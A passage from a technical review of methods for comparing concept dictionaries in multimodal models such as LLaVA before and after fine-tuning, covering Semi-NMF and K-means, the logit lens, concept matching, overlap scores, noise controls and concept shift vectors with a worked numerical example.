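| 30 others | 0.050 | 0.156 | 0.452 | 0.443 |

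PCA concepts share almost no words but describe the pictures poorly, while K-means concepts describe them well but repeat each other. Parekh and colleagues chose Semi-NMF because it does reasonably well in both respects.

They also checked whether a concept's words fit its own example pictures. For Semi-NMF, the vast majority of concepts scored higher with their own words than with random ones, on both measures. They published this result only for Semi-NMF, as a scatter plot, so it can't be used to rank the methods.

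CLIPScore does not seem to favour a model whose encoder is also a CLIP network. When Parekh and colleagues repeated the test with two other encoders, one trained to classify ImageNet pictures and one trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, the scores barely changed. For "bus" they were 0.644 and 0.627, compared with 0.634 for CLIP.

The results for LLaVA, whose language backbone had undergone multimodal training, look similar but slightly weaker. Semi-NMF scored 0.595 for "dog", 0.591 for "bus", 0.640 for "train" and 0.621 for "cat", compared with 0.51 to 0.54 for random words. The Simple baseline scored higher on "bus" and "cat". Overlap ranged from 0.09 to 0.17 for Semi-NMF and from 0.38 to 0.55 for K-means.

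### Why K-means for comparing models

Khayatan and colleagues nevertheless used K-means to compare base and fine-tuned models, citing its simplicity and the straightforward arithmetic it allows on concepts. A K-means concept is an average of hidden states, so if fine-tuning shifts those states, the concept shifts by the average of their shifts. A Semi-NMF concept has no such simple relation to the images that activate it.

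The choice makes the labels harder to interpret. If concepts in the base model's dictionary share 40% or 50% of their words, finding similar words in the fine-tuned model is weak evidence that a particular concept survived. When displaying concepts for "bus", Khayatan and colleagues left out words that were common across the dictionary, such as "bus" and "vehicle", which makes the labels easier to tell apart. Anyone counting the words shared between models (the T-Overlap measure) should state whether the count includes these common words.

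K-means can also exaggerate change. A photograph of a red bus outside a station may be nearly as close to a "red" concept as to a "station" concept. A small shift in its hidden state can then move it from one group to the other, while its Semi-NMF activations would change only slightly. Fitting Semi-NMF to the same states takes much less compute than extracting them, and a change that appears under both methods is more credible.

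### How many concepts

The user chooses the number of concepts, $K$, which determines how finely the dictionary divides a word's hidden states. If $K$ is too small, bulldogs and toy dogs end up in the same concept. A large $K$ might split "black dog" into black dogs indoors and black dogs on grass, and it leaves more concepts to label.

Parekh and colleagues chose 20 concepts because that was generally the smallest number that cut the reconstruction error, $\|Z - UV\|^2$, to half of what it was with no concepts. Up to half of the squared error could therefore remain. The concepts won't show any changes fine-tuning makes in that remainder, so the error is worth reporting for both models.

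They also tried 10, 30 and 50 concepts for "dog" and "cat". CLIPScore stayed high and fell slightly only for very small dictionaries, while overlap generally decreased as $K$ grew. Khayatan and colleagues varied $K$ from 5 to 60 and found little effect on how well they could predict the fine-tuned model's concepts from the base model's. These results suggest that the scores are robust to $K$, but the labels may not be, so a claim that fine-tuning created or removed a concept should hold at several values of $K$.

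### How far to trust the words

Multiplying a hidden state by $W_U$ to see which words it favours is known as the logit lens, after a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist. At the last layer, the operation has a clear meaning. Leaving aside the model's final normalisation and the approximation error,

$$W_U z \approx \sum_k v_k \, W_U u_k$$

so a concept's top words are the ones whose scores it raises most at that position. Since the position outputs "bus", the list will favour words that could have appeared in place of "bus", and these need not describe the picture.

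Two of the word lists that Khayatan and colleagues show for "bus" illustrate this. One reads "operator", "group", "company", "boat", and the other "guide", "ism", "ing", "ist". All eight can follow "tour", as in "tour operator", "tour boat" and "tourist", but a reader who missed this might label the first list "business" and give up on the second. It is likely that these captions said "tour bus" and that the concepts reflect the preceding word. Checking the saved captions would settle the question.

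The final normalisation can also affect which words a concept gets. Both research groups write the text grounding as $W_U u_k$, which omits this step, whereas *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) includes it in its version of the logit lens. Normalisation usually rescales each coordinate by a different learned weight, which can change how the words rank. If fine-tuning changed those weights or $W_U$, the same concept vector could get different words in the two models. Reading each concept through both models' output layers would show whether this happens.

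The words attached to a concept are less reliable at earlier layers. Parekh and colleagues found that their concepts for "dog" still separated the images well there, even where the words didn't match the pictures. At these layers, the example pictures are a better guide to what a concept represents.

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) measured the problem across 15 multimodal models in *LatentLens*. They sampled hidden states at visual token positions, showed GPT-5 the corresponding image patch with the top five words, and asked whether any word related to the image. GPT-5's judgements agreed substantially with human ones on 1,020 cases (Cohen's κ of 0.68). Averaged over models and layers, the logit lens made only 24% of visual tokens interpretable. In the nine models that Krojer and colleagues trained, the share stayed below 25% at lower layers. It reached 60–80% at layers 24 and 30 in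 those built on the OLMo language model, though three of the nine showed no such rise.

Their own method compares a hidden state with stored hidden states of words in about three million captions and returns the nearest matches. It made 68% of the visual tokens interpretable, so much of the failure to interpret them came from how the hidden states were read, not from the hidden states themselves. They also saw the logit lens predict continuations, as "ist" continues "tour". For example, it returned "potato" for a picture containing the written word "couch".

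These percentages don't transfer directly to concepts for a word like "bus", which come from a text position at a late layer, where the logit lens works best. They are more relevant to decomposing visual tokens or middle layers. Parekh and colleagues suggested improving their word lists with the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, but Krojer and colleagues found that it didn't help with visual tokens.

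A researcher could look up concept vectors in the same store of captions, although Krojer and colleagues tested only individual visual tokens. In a subset of models, 67% of tokens were interpretable when the store held 1% of the data (about 250 MB), compared with 72% when it held all the data. The captions come from Visual Genome, which would be a poor choice for models fine-tuned on that dataset, because the labels could repeat the training data.

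Hidden states from late layers can be hard to interpret as words. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), image patches at layers 26 to 28 decoded mostly into punctuation, articles and prepositions. After a component common to text representations was removed, the same patches gave words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". The filter that Parekh and colleagues apply would hide this problem because it deletes stop words and punctuation and presents whatever is left. It is worth recording how many of the top 15 entries survive the filter, since a label deserves less confidence if only two do than if twelve do.

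The layer at which readings become useful also depends on the model. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) tracked the difference in score between the correct word and the highest-scoring wrong word. In some model families, this difference stayed near zero for many layers and then rose sharply, while in others it peaked earlier. A layer that works for LLaVA may therefore work poorly for another model.

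If the logit lens doesn't show the word for a concept, that is weak evidence that the hidden state lacks the concept. *The Elephant in the Question* applied the logit lens and two refinements of it to models that can both read and generate images. At the layer where the study inserted hidden states, the object's name was rarely among the ten most likely words, but at later tokens the plain logit lens often found it.

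A word's rank in the full vocabulary can reveal changes that a list of top words doesn't show. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) computes the rank of every vocabulary word for LLaVA's visual tokens. Applied to concepts, this would distinguish a model in which "street" moved from rank 16 to rank 14 from one in which it moved from rank 9,000 to rank 14, whereas a top-15 list would show only that the word had appeared. *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge* (2026) automatically checks the words for visual tokens by counting how often one of the top five matches an object label that COCO's annotators gave the picture. The check covers only objects, so it can't validate a concept for colour or mood.

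A correct label doesn't prove that the model uses the concept. Parekh and colleagues say they aim to understand representations, not to explain outputs, and Krojer and colleagues list the effect on behaviour among the things they didn't study. At the last layer, a component can influence only the choice of the next word, because later positions attend to hidden states from earlier layers and never to the last layer's output. If the next word is "dog" with or without a "black" component, then that component had no effect at that point, however well it describes the picture. The same information may still have mattered at an earlier layer. Testing this requires changing the hidden state there and observing whether the caption changes.

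## Matching concepts across the two models and measuring change

The procedure so far turns one model's hidden states into about 20 labelled concepts. To compare two models, the researcher can describe both with the same concepts or find a separate set for each.

### One dictionary or two

The simpler choice is to keep the base model's dictionary $U^a$ and project the fine-tuned model's hidden states onto it, as one would for a new image. Each fine-tuned state then splits into two parts:

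$$b_m = U^a v_m + r_m$$

Here $v_m$ holds the activations, and the residual $r_m$ is the part the base concepts can't reproduce. The concept vectors stay the same, so their labels do too, and changes in the activations show the effect of fine-tuning directly. For example, the average activation of a "street" concept might rise from 0.8 in the base model to 1.3 in the fine-tuned model on the same images. With K-means, the equivalent measure is the number of images that move from one group to another.

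However, the base dictionary can describe only what it has vectors for. If fine-tuning adds a direction for indoor settings that no base concept covers, much of it will end up in the residual, and the rest will change the activations of base concepts that point partly the same way. K-means makes this even harder to notice because it assigns every hidden state to a group, however far away the nearest one is.

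The size of the residual gives some warning of this:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_m \|r_m\|^2}{\sum_m \|b_m\|^2}$$

The researcher should compute the same ratio for base-model states from images not used to fit the dictionary. That ratio won't be zero, since 20 concepts can leave up to half of the squared error unexplained. If it is 0.45 for the base model and 0.60 for the fine-tuned model, the difference suggests that the fine-tuned states contain something the base concepts can't represent. Decomposing the residuals might show what it is.

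The other choice is to fit a dictionary to each model, as Khayatan and colleagues did. A new concept can then appear with its own vector, words and pictures. But the numbering of concepts is arbitrary, so concept 7 in one dictionary need not correspond to concept 7 in the other. The researcher has to match them, and can mistake a bad match for a change in the model.

Fitting one dictionary to both models' states together would avoid the need to match concepts and still allow for content that is new after fine-tuning. However, if fine-tuning moves all the hidden states for "bus" in the same direction, and by more than the distance between concepts, K-means will group the states by model instead of by content. Subtracting each model's average state first would prevent this, but it would also discard the shared movement, which the researcher may want to measure. A researcher can reasonably start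 with the base dictionary, which needs no extra fitting, and fit a second one if the residual has grown.

### Nearest match and one-to-one match

To see how each concept changed, Khayatan and colleagues match every base concept $u_i^a$ to the fine-tuned concept with the highest cosine similarity:

$$m(i) = \arg\max_{j} \; \cos(u_i^a, u_j^b), \qquad \cos(u, u') = \frac{u \cdot u'}{\|u\|\,\|u'\|}$$

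The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, whatever their lengths. Under this rule, every base concept gets a match, but several base concepts can share the same fine-tuned concept, and some fine-tuned concepts may get no match. Khayatan and colleagues note that some of their base concepts matched the same fine-tuned concept.

They used a different rule when testing how well the base concepts could predict the fine-tuned ones. That test had to cover every fine-tuned concept, so they required one-to-one matches. They found these by optimal transport, a family of methods for pairing two sets at the lowest total cost. With $S_{ij}$ for the cosine between base concept $i$ and fine-tuned concept $j$, the problem is

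$$\min_{\gamma} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\,(1 - S_{ij}) \quad \text{subject to } \gamma_{ij} \in \{0,1\},\; \sum_j \gamma_{ij} = 1,\; \sum_i \gamma_{ij} = 1$$

An entry $\gamma_{ij} = 1$ means that $i$ and $j$ form a pair, and the constraints give every concept exactly one partner.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose each dictionary has three concepts for "bus", with these cosines:

| Base concept | Fine-tuned "street, market" | Fine-tuned "station, road" | Fine-tuned "park, forest" |
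|---|---|---|---|
| "street, busy" | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| "city, building" | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| "red, yellow" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Nearest-cosine matching sends both "street, busy" and "city, building" to "street, market". It sends "red, yellow" to "station, road" and leaves "park, forest" without a match. One-to-one matching pairs "street, busy" with "station, road", "city, building" with "street, market", and "red, yellow" with "park, forest". The cosines in this pairing sum to 2.20, and no other complete pairing exceeds 1.95.

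A researcher would conclude from the nearest matches that two concepts had merged and a concept for parks had appeared, but from the one-to-one matches that a colour concept had turned into a park concept. One-to-one matching pairs "red, yellow" with "park, forest" mainly because the other concepts were already matched. It can't represent a merger, an appearance or a disappearance when both models have the same number of concepts, because every concept must have a partner.

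*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) avoids this problem. It compares text-only language models at different stages of fine-tuning, and the final model, Tulu, with the Llama model it is based on. It uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for the task, to find the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total penalty, but adds dummy nodes that a concept can pair with instead of a real one. In the "bus" example, suppose the penalty for leaving a concept unmatched is 0.2. Leaving both "red, yellow" and "park, forest" unmatched then adds 0.4, which is less than the 0.45 for pairing them, so the method would report one lost concept and one new one. The number of new concepts depends on the penalty for unmatched concepts, which the researcher has to choose.

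The direction of matching also matters. Matching from the base model to the fine-tuned model covers every base concept, so it can reveal those that have lost their counterpart, but it can miss new concepts, as it missed "park, forest" above. Also matching in reverse helps find new concepts, by identifying fine-tuned concepts with no close base concept. Khayatan and colleagues place both emerging and disappearing concepts among those with low overlap, although they match only from base to fine-tuned. A low score in that direction is evidence that a base concept disappeared or changed, but it provides little evidence about whether another concept is new.

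If both models have a hidden state for every image, the researcher can also match concepts by their images, without using cosines or words. For example, if a base concept's group has 60 images and 48 of them fall into a single group in the fine-tuned dictionary, the two groups probably correspond. A table of these counts also shows where two base groups merge into one and where one base group splits. Comparing whole groups works better than comparing the five example images for each concept, because a slight change in activations can replace most of the top five.

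### Counting shared words

Once two concepts have been matched, Khayatan and colleagues compare their words. With $T(u)$ for the set of words that describe concept $u$, the Text Grounding Overlap is

$$\text{T-Overlap}(u, u') = 100 \times \frac{|T(u) \cap T(u')|}{|T(u)|}$$

Suppose a base concept for "bus" has the words "street", "red", "car", "van" and "yellow", and its match has "street", "car", "station", "market" and "road". They share "street" and "car", so the T-Overlap is 40%.

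The denominator counts only the words of $u$, so swapping the two concepts can change the T-Overlap if filtering leaves lists of different lengths. If one list has 12 words, the other has 8 and they share 6, the T-Overlap is 50% in one direction and 75% in the other. Taking the same number of words for each concept after filtering avoids this.

Low values are harder to identify because K-means concepts for one word can share many of their words. If all the concepts have 5 of their 15 words in common, T-Overlap can't fall below 33%, even when the other words are completely different. A T-Overlap of 50% between a base concept and its match could be no higher than that between two different concepts from the same dictionary. Reporting the average overlap within each dictionary alongside the overlap between models would show whether this is the case.

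### Fine-tuning on places, colours and sentiments

In their main experiment, Khayatan and colleagues compared LLaVA with three versions of it, each fine-tuned on a different subset of Visual Genome (places, colours or sentiments). They included a caption in a subset if it contained one of that subset's keywords. For fine-tuning, they used the LoRA settings that LLaVA's developers recommend, including a learning rate of 0.0002.

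In the slides *Explainability framework for large multimodal models*, Cord, one of the researchers on this work, illustrates the fine-tuning with captions such as "Grasses growing on a sandy beach" and "School desk has white top". The second caption describes a desk, and presumably qualified as a place caption because it contains the word "school". A subset chosen by keyword is therefore only roughly about its topic.

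Khayatan and colleagues used 20 concepts per dictionary in the quantitative comparisons. The hidden states came from COCO, whose captions usually describe the whole image and focus on its central object. This is a fairer test than reusing the fine-tuning captions, because any place words have to appear in the hidden states for ordinary pictures.

They repeated the analysis on an older captioning model much like the one in Parekh and colleagues' study. They call this the single-task setting, in contrast to LLaVA, which learned many tasks. Here they chose the learning rate and LoRA rank separately for each subset. Differences between the model's place, colour and sentiment versions could therefore come from the training settings or the number of samples as well as from the topic.

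For the word "person", the place-tuned LLaVA has more concepts related to settings than the base model. The base model's concepts include one with the words "player", "professional", "photograph" and "tennis", and another with "adult", "hand", "youth" and "figure". The fine-tuned model's concepts include one with "work", "library", "table" and "school", and another with "wall", "concrete", "metal" and "park". The base model already represented some settings, since one of its concepts has "mountain", "winter" and "ski". Cord also shows the lists "nurse, young, doctor, mother" and "nurse, hospital, doctor, young" for "person". These look like the same concept before and after fine-tuning, with the place "hospital" replacing the family role "mother".

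The results for "bus" are more mixed. Place words appear throughout the fine-tuned model's concepts, but the general themes persist, and Khayatan and colleagues give "street" as an example of a smooth change. Other concepts seem to be new, such as one with "cross", "house", "district" and "school", and one with "building", "style", "crossing" and "type". Neither "district" nor "crossing" was a keyword for the place subset, so the new concepts don't simply repeat the keyword list. But the model trained on every word in the captions that the keywords selected, and captions that mention streets may well mention crossings too.

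Khayatan and colleagues sort the changes into two groups:

- *Refined concepts* keep much of their meaning and become more specialised towards the fine-tuning topic. Their T-Overlap is relatively high. One example appears to be a concept with "photograph", "slice", "plate" and "hand", whose match has "plate", "table", "piece" and "restaurant".
- *Completely changed concepts* have a relatively low T-Overlap. In what seems to be such a case, "beautiful", "child", "photograph" and "picture" give way to "red", "shadow", "sand" and "beach".

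Khayatan and colleagues give no cut-off between the groups. Judging by the words shown, the "plate" concept shares only one word in four with its match, so telling the groups apart relies partly on someone looking at the words and pictures. One person can see that a plate in a restaurant continues the theme of food on a plate, but another might place the boundary elsewhere. The T-Overlap scores also vary a lot between concepts and between the three fine-tuned models. They suggest that the size and complexity of the datasets, or their similarity to the original training data, might explain this variation. Khayatan and colleagues didn't vary these factors separately, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them matters.

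### Drift during training

Khayatan and colleagues also tracked concepts for "dog" during training. At several stages, they found the closest match for each original concept and recorded the cosine similarity and the T-Overlap. Both measures kept falling throughout training for all three subsets. The 20 concepts drifted by different amounts, and the two about hot dogs drifted less than most.

Fine-tuning on places, colours or sentiments may have had less effect on how the model represents food. But hot dogs also look very different from dogs, so their hidden states probably form tight groups far from the rest. K-means would then find almost the same two groups at every stage, while the boundaries between, say, small dogs and young dogs would move each time. The hot dog concepts would therefore score higher even if fine-tuning had moved every hidden state by the same amount.

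One way to separate these explanations is to keep each image in its original group and average the fine-tuned model's hidden states over that group, which requires no new clustering. Concept shift vectors, covered in the next section, work this way.

Results for individual concepts are worth reporting even if an average is available. *Capsule Lens* (2026) studies Qwen2-VL, a multimodal model, as it is trained to answer questions about images with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method. It measures how far each concept's axis moves at five layers and ranks the concepts by the total. For the 20 concepts that moved most by step 200, most of the movement was at layer 27. Yet the average of another measure of concept geometry, axis span, stayed between about 0.71 and 0.74 at that layer across five checkpoints, so that average alone would have shown little change during training.

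### When the measures mislead

Cosine similarity can stay high while a concept's words change. A K-means concept for "bus" is an average of hidden states that all come just before the model writes "bus". These states have a lot in common, so every concept contains a large shared component $\mu$ plus a smaller part $d$ that sets it apart from the others. Suppose $\mu$ has length 10, each $d$ has length 3, and all of these are at right angles. The cosine between two such concepts is then

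$$\cos(\mu + d_1,\; \mu + d_2) = \frac{10^2}{10^2 + 3^2} \approx 0.92$$

Two concepts whose distinctive parts have nothing in common therefore look nearly identical. Even if the distinctive parts point in opposite directions, the concepts' cosine similarity is still about 0.83.

Subtracting $\mu$ first gives cosines of 0 and −1, which describe the relation much better. Subtracting the base model's average from both sets of concepts preserves any shift that fine-tuning caused in all of them, while subtracting each model's own average removes that shift and leaves only changes in how the concepts differ from one another. Researchers should report which average they subtracted, since the same two models can appear to drift a lot by one method and very little by the other.

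*ALPS* (2026) reports a similar case in vision encoders, comparing their features for 5,000 COCO images before and after further training. For SigLIP 2, the average cosine between corresponding image patches was 0.81 on the raw features and 0.72 on standardised ones. For CLIP, the figures were 0.77 and 0.71. *ALPS* concludes that a high average cosine isn't enough to preserve an encoder's link with language, at least for these ways of summarising the patches. The experiment didn't involve hidden states in a language model, but it is a reason not to treat a cosine of 0.8 or 0.9 as proof that little of importance changed.

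The cosine also doesn't measure changes in length. If the hidden states for "red bus" and "yellow bus" move closer together, the direction from one to the other may stay the same while the model separates them less clearly. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measures this kind of change in text-only language models. For each concept, it compares the distance between the average hidden states of positive and negative examples before and after fine-tuning, dividing the later distance by the earlier one. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, shrank this distance for some concepts but left others, such as stereotypes, comparatively stable. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers mostly preserved it. Changes in the representations correlated with changes in behaviour for all seven concepts studied, even after a correction for multiple tests. These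 correlations don't prove causation, and the study defined its concepts with chosen examples instead of finding them by clustering. Still, the results suggest recording the length of a difference as well as its direction.

T-Overlap has almost the opposite weakness, because it can fall a long way when the meaning has hardly changed. If "road" replaces "street", then "street" counts as fully lost, just as it would if "giraffe" replaced it. A word that falls just below the cut-off also counts as lost.

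There are two fairly simple remedies. The researcher can correlate the two concepts' scores over the whole vocabulary, $W_U u$ and $W_U u'$, after subtracting the average score vector for all "bus" concepts, which requires no cut-off. The researcher can also use a separate text-embedding model to measure how similar each word in one list is to the nearest word in the other, so that "road" gets partial credit for "street". The correlation still depends on the output vocabulary, and partial credit depends on the embedding model's similarity scores, so both are better as additions to T-Overlap than as replacements.

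If the cosine is high and T-Overlap is low, the centred cosine can help explain why. If it is also high, the words probably changed places near the cut-off. If it is low, the concept's distinctive part moved, but the common component kept the uncentred cosine high. T-Overlap can also be high while the cosine is low if the vector moved in directions that barely affect the top words. The change may then be visible in the example pictures but not in the words.

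### How much two dictionaries of the same model differ

Comparing a model with itself also gives imperfect scores. K-means can produce different groups from a different starting guess, and a different sample of images gives different averages. Either will lower the T-Overlap and the cosine without any fine-tuning. The scores for a base model and a fine-tuned model therefore mean little until the researcher has compared the base model with itself using the same procedure.

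Suppose two dictionaries of the base model have an average T-Overlap of 70%, and the base and fine-tuned dictionaries have 55%. Only the 15-point difference is evidence of change from fine-tuning, because the other 30 points of missing overlap appear even without it.

Khayatan and colleagues don't describe a control of this kind. In their ablations, they vary the number of concepts, the layer and the size of the shift, but don't compare the base model with itself using a different random start or a different set of images. Checking their public code, xl-vlms, for such a test could avoid the need to write one from scratch.

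The decline over training is some evidence that clustering noise isn't the only cause. Noise alone would make scores drop at the first checkpoint and then stay roughly level, so real movement of the hidden states better explains a steady fall in both measures. The decline doesn't show how much of the fall is real, though, and it is weaker evidence for dividing concepts into refined and completely changed ones. A base concept might have a low T-Overlap because K-means would have split that part of the data differently anyway.

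The control should match the main comparison. If both dictionaries come from the same images, the simplest test is to refit the base dictionary to those images from, say, 50 different starting points, and match each refit to the original with the rule used in the main comparison. Any default restarts in the software should also be the same in both.

To include the effect of the images, the researcher can split the shared images at random into two halves:

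1. Fit a base dictionary to each half, and a fine-tuned dictionary to the second half only.
2. Match the two base dictionaries with each other and record the scores.
3. Match the base dictionary from the first half with the fine-tuned dictionary from the second half and record the scores.
4. Repeat with new random halves.

Steps 2 and 3 use the same numbers of images and always compare different images, so the gap between their scores comes from the change of model. This design halves the data, which makes each dictionary noisier. For a word with only a few hundred images, the noise may hide all but drastic changes.

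Each concept needs its own noise floor, because some concepts are much more stable than others. A T-Overlap of 35% with the fine-tuned model is strong evidence of change if the concept usually keeps 95% of its words when the researcher refits the base model, but no evidence if it usually keeps 40%. With 20 concepts and a threshold that 5% of unchanged concepts would fail by chance, about one will look changed even if fine-tuning did nothing. The refits can also guide the penalty for unmatched concepts, since a pair should stay unmatched only if its cosine is lower than most of those between refits of the base model.

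This control can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of further training. Visual Genome captions are often short descriptions of part of a picture, so training on any of them could change how a model represents "bus". A model fine-tuned on randomly chosen Visual Genome captions, with the same number of samples and the same settings, would show how much of the change is unrelated to places. The three existing fine-tuned models provide a partial check. If a concept changes in the same way after training on places, colours and sentiments, the change probably reflects something the three training sets have in common, such as caption style.

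### Finding an expected change and discovering an unknown one

Even with every control in place, the Visual Genome experiment would test only a limited claim. Khayatan and colleagues trained a model on captions chosen for their place words and found more place words in its concepts. They describe the stronger emphasis on places in the "person" example as expected and rightly call it a sanity check, since there would be little reason to trust the method elsewhere if it had failed to find place words. But anyone who knows the training topic when reading the concepts will tend to notice "station" and "park" and pay less attention to words that don't fit.

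Discovering changes is harder because the researcher doesn't know in advance which words to check. The method examines one token of interest at a time, so a researcher who studies only "bus" and "person" won't see that the model now represents "knife" differently. A reasonable start would be to run the comparison over many words and rank them by how far their scores fall below the noise floor, although each additional word adds extraction time.

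*DriftScope* (2026) automates this kind of search for text-to-image diffusion models. It optimises a prompt to find the words on which a base model and its adapted version disagree most, rather than checking a fixed list of concepts. Both models start from the same random noise and follow the same sampling schedule, so any difference comes from the prompt and the weights. The method outputs a ranked list of concepts, which can include some that the developer never meant to change. It compares generated images, so it would need substantial changes to work on hidden states in a model that writes captions.

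A harder test of the concept comparison would hide the training topic from the person running it. One researcher could fine-tune several copies of LLaVA, some on random captions and some on captions with a hidden pattern, such as buses that appear only in rain. A second researcher would receive the models without the data and try to identify which copies had a pattern and what it was. Counting the correct answers, and the patterns reported in copies that had none, would indicate how well the method finds changes that the second researcher wasn't told about.

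## Computing concept shift vectors and testing what they recover

Cosine similarity and T-Overlap measure how far a concept has moved, but not in which direction. Khayatan and colleagues describe the direction with a concept shift vector, the average change from the base model to the fine-tuned one in the hidden states that belong to one base concept. They add this vector to the base concept and check whether the result resembles a concept found in the fine-tuned model. It usually does, at least in part. But when the concepts come from K-means, some of that resemblance follows from the definitions alone, and measuring how much requires further baselines.

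### Defining the shift

The calculation starts from paired hidden states, $a_m$ from the base model and $b_m$ from the fine-tuned model, for the same image $x_m$. Each image belongs to the base concept with the largest activation:

$$A_k = \{\, m : k = \arg\max_i |v_i^a(x_m)| \,\}$$

With K-means, $A_k$ is simply the group of images that produced concept $k$. The shift for one image is $\delta_m = b_m - a_m$, and the concept shift vector is the mean over the group:

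$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{|A_k|} \sum_{m \in A_k} (b_m - a_m)$$

Adding it to the base concept gives the shifted concept:

$$u_k^s = u_k^a + \alpha\, \Delta_k$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much of the shift to add. At $\alpha = 0$ the base concept stays as it was, and at $\alpha = 1$ it moves by the full average shift. The researcher uses the fine-tuned model's own dictionary only to evaluate the result.

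A shift vector has the same number of dimensions as a concept vector, so the unembedding matrix can translate it into words too. The highest entries of $W_U \Delta_k$ correspond to the words whose scores rose most between the base concept and the shifted one. This list can be more informative than the shifted concept's own top 15 words, because a word such as "station" may have risen a long way without reaching the top 15.

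Khayatan and colleagues define two scores for these vectors. Shift consistency measures how well the individual shifts agree with their average:

$$\text{Consistency}(u_k^a) = \frac{1}{|A_k|} \sum_{m \in A_k} \cos(\delta_m, \Delta_k)$$

It equals 1 if every image in the group moved in the same direction, even if some moved further than others. Concept recovery measures whether the shift brought the concept closer to its match in the fine-tuned model. If $u^b$ is that match, then

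$$CR_k = \frac{\cos(u^b, u_k^s) - \cos(u^b, u_k^a)}{\cos(u^b, u_k^a)}$$

The score is positive if the shifted concept is closer to the match than the base concept was, and negative if it is further away.

### A worked example

Suppose hidden states had two coordinates instead of 4,096, and six images of buses fell into two base concepts. Images 1 to 3 belong to concept 1, "red", and images 4 to 6 belong to concept 2, "station".

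| Image | Base state | Fine-tuned state | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | (5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (5, 2) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (4, 1) | (1, 5) | (−3, 4) |
| 4 | (0, 4) | (0, 5) | (0, 1) |
| 5 | (2, 4) | (2, 5) | (0, 1) |
| 6 | (1, 4) | (1, 5) | (0, 1) |

The base concepts are the group means, (4, 1) and (1, 4). Image 3 might show a red bus outside a station. The base model groups it with the red buses, but after fine-tuning its state is identical to image 6's. K-means on the fine-tuned states therefore puts images 1 and 2 in one group and the other four in a second, and the fine-tuned concepts are (5, 1) and (1, 5). Matching by cosine similarity pairs "red" with (5, 1) and "station" with (1, 5).

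All three images in concept 2 moved by (0, 1), so its consistency is 1. Adding the shift turns (1, 4) into (1, 5), which recovers the fine-tuned concept exactly.

In concept 1, two images moved by (1, 0) and one by (−3, 4), so the average shift is about (−0.33, 1.33). The cosines of the three individual shifts with this average are −0.24, −0.24 and 0.92. Their mean, about 0.15, is the consistency. The shifted concept is about (3.67, 2.33). Its cosine with the match is 0.933, whereas the base concept's was 0.999, so recovery is about −0.07. Image 3 moved five times as far as the others and pulled the average toward its own shift, so the average describes none of the three images well.

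The example also shows a flaw in the recovery score. Concept 2 scores about 0.001, even though the shift recovered it perfectly, because its cosine with its match was already 0.999. If the starting cosine is $c$, recovery can't exceed $(1-c)/c$. That limit is 0.67 for a concept that starts at 0.6 and 0.11 for one that starts at 0.9, so scores for concepts with different starting cosines aren't comparable.

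Distances give a clearer picture than cosines here. The shift reduces concept 2's distance from its match from 1 to 0, but increases concept 1's from 1 to 1.89. K-means itself uses distances, and unlike cosines, they also reflect changes in length. It is best to report each concept's distances before and after the shift, because their ratio becomes unstable when the base concept hardly moved.

A smaller problem is that every shift contributes to the average it is compared with, which biases consistency upward. If $n$ shifts of equal length pointed in unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space, their consistency would be about $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of 0. That is 0.1 for 100 images but 0.5 for four. Comparing each shift with the average of the others removes the bias. For concept 1, this changes the score from 0.15 to −0.50, which better reflects how badly the three shifts disagree.

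### Results for 14 words

The main test covered 14 tokens of interest in LLaVA: dog, bed, person, boat, book, bus, car, chair, laptop, orange, surfboard, skateboard, traffic light and cell phone. Khayatan and colleagues paired the base and fine-tuned concepts one to one, then measured the T-Overlap of each pair twice, first with the original base concept and then with the shifted one.

Shifting raised the average T-Overlap for most words in all three fine-tuned models. Khayatan and colleagues published the averages as bars without printed values, so readers can only estimate the size of the improvements. In the chart's caption, they fairly describe the recovery as partial.

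For five concepts in a smaller captioning model, the reported cosine similarities with the fine-tuned matches rose from between 0.60 and 0.72 for the original concepts to between 0.90 and 0.99 for the shifted ones. These gains are large, with an average recovery of about 0.46, but five concepts chosen for an illustration may not be typical.

The matching procedure chooses the pairs that give the *unshifted* concepts the highest total cosine. If anything, this favours the baseline, so it doesn't explain the improvement. If a base concept moved a long way, it may be paired with the wrong fine-tuned concept, which would make a good shift look like a failure. Matching concepts by the images they share would reduce this risk.

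### What the shift does to a K-means concept

Under the K-means constraint that Parekh and colleagues describe, each concept is the mean of its group. Substituting this mean into the formula for the shifted concept, with $\alpha = 1$, gives

$$u_k^s = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m \in A_k} a_m + \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m \in A_k} (b_m - a_m) = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m \in A_k} b_m$$

The base states cancel, so the shifted concept is exactly the average of the *fine-tuned* states over the images that the base model had grouped together. Khayatan and colleagues don't state this identity, but it follows from their definitions. In the worked example, the fine-tuned states of images 1 to 3 average to (3.67, 2.33), the same point that the shift vector gave.

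The fine-tuned concept is also an average of fine-tuned states, but over the images that K-means groups together in the fine-tuned model. Recovery therefore compares two averages that differ only in which images they include. If K-means finds the same groups in both models, the averages are identical and recovery is perfect, but they usually differ if images have changed groups, as image 3 did.

The test can recover a group's centre perfectly even when its images shift in different directions. Suppose the fine-tuned states of images 1 to 3 were (5, 3), (5, −1) and (5, 1). Their shifts would be (1, 3), (1, −3) and (1, 0), with a consistency of 0.54. The three images would still form one group centred at (5, 1), and the average shift of (1, 0) would recover that centre exactly. Perfect recovery therefore shows that a group stayed together, but not that fine-tuning moved its members by a common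 vector.

Partial recovery is harder to interpret. It may mean that most of a group survived, but a movement shared by every image would also bring the shifted concepts closer to the fine-tuned ones, even if the groups had mixed substantially. Comparing the two lists of group members, for instance with the adjusted Rand index, tests more directly whether the groups survived. This index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. In the worked example it is 0.32, because with only six images, one image changing group lowers the index a lot.

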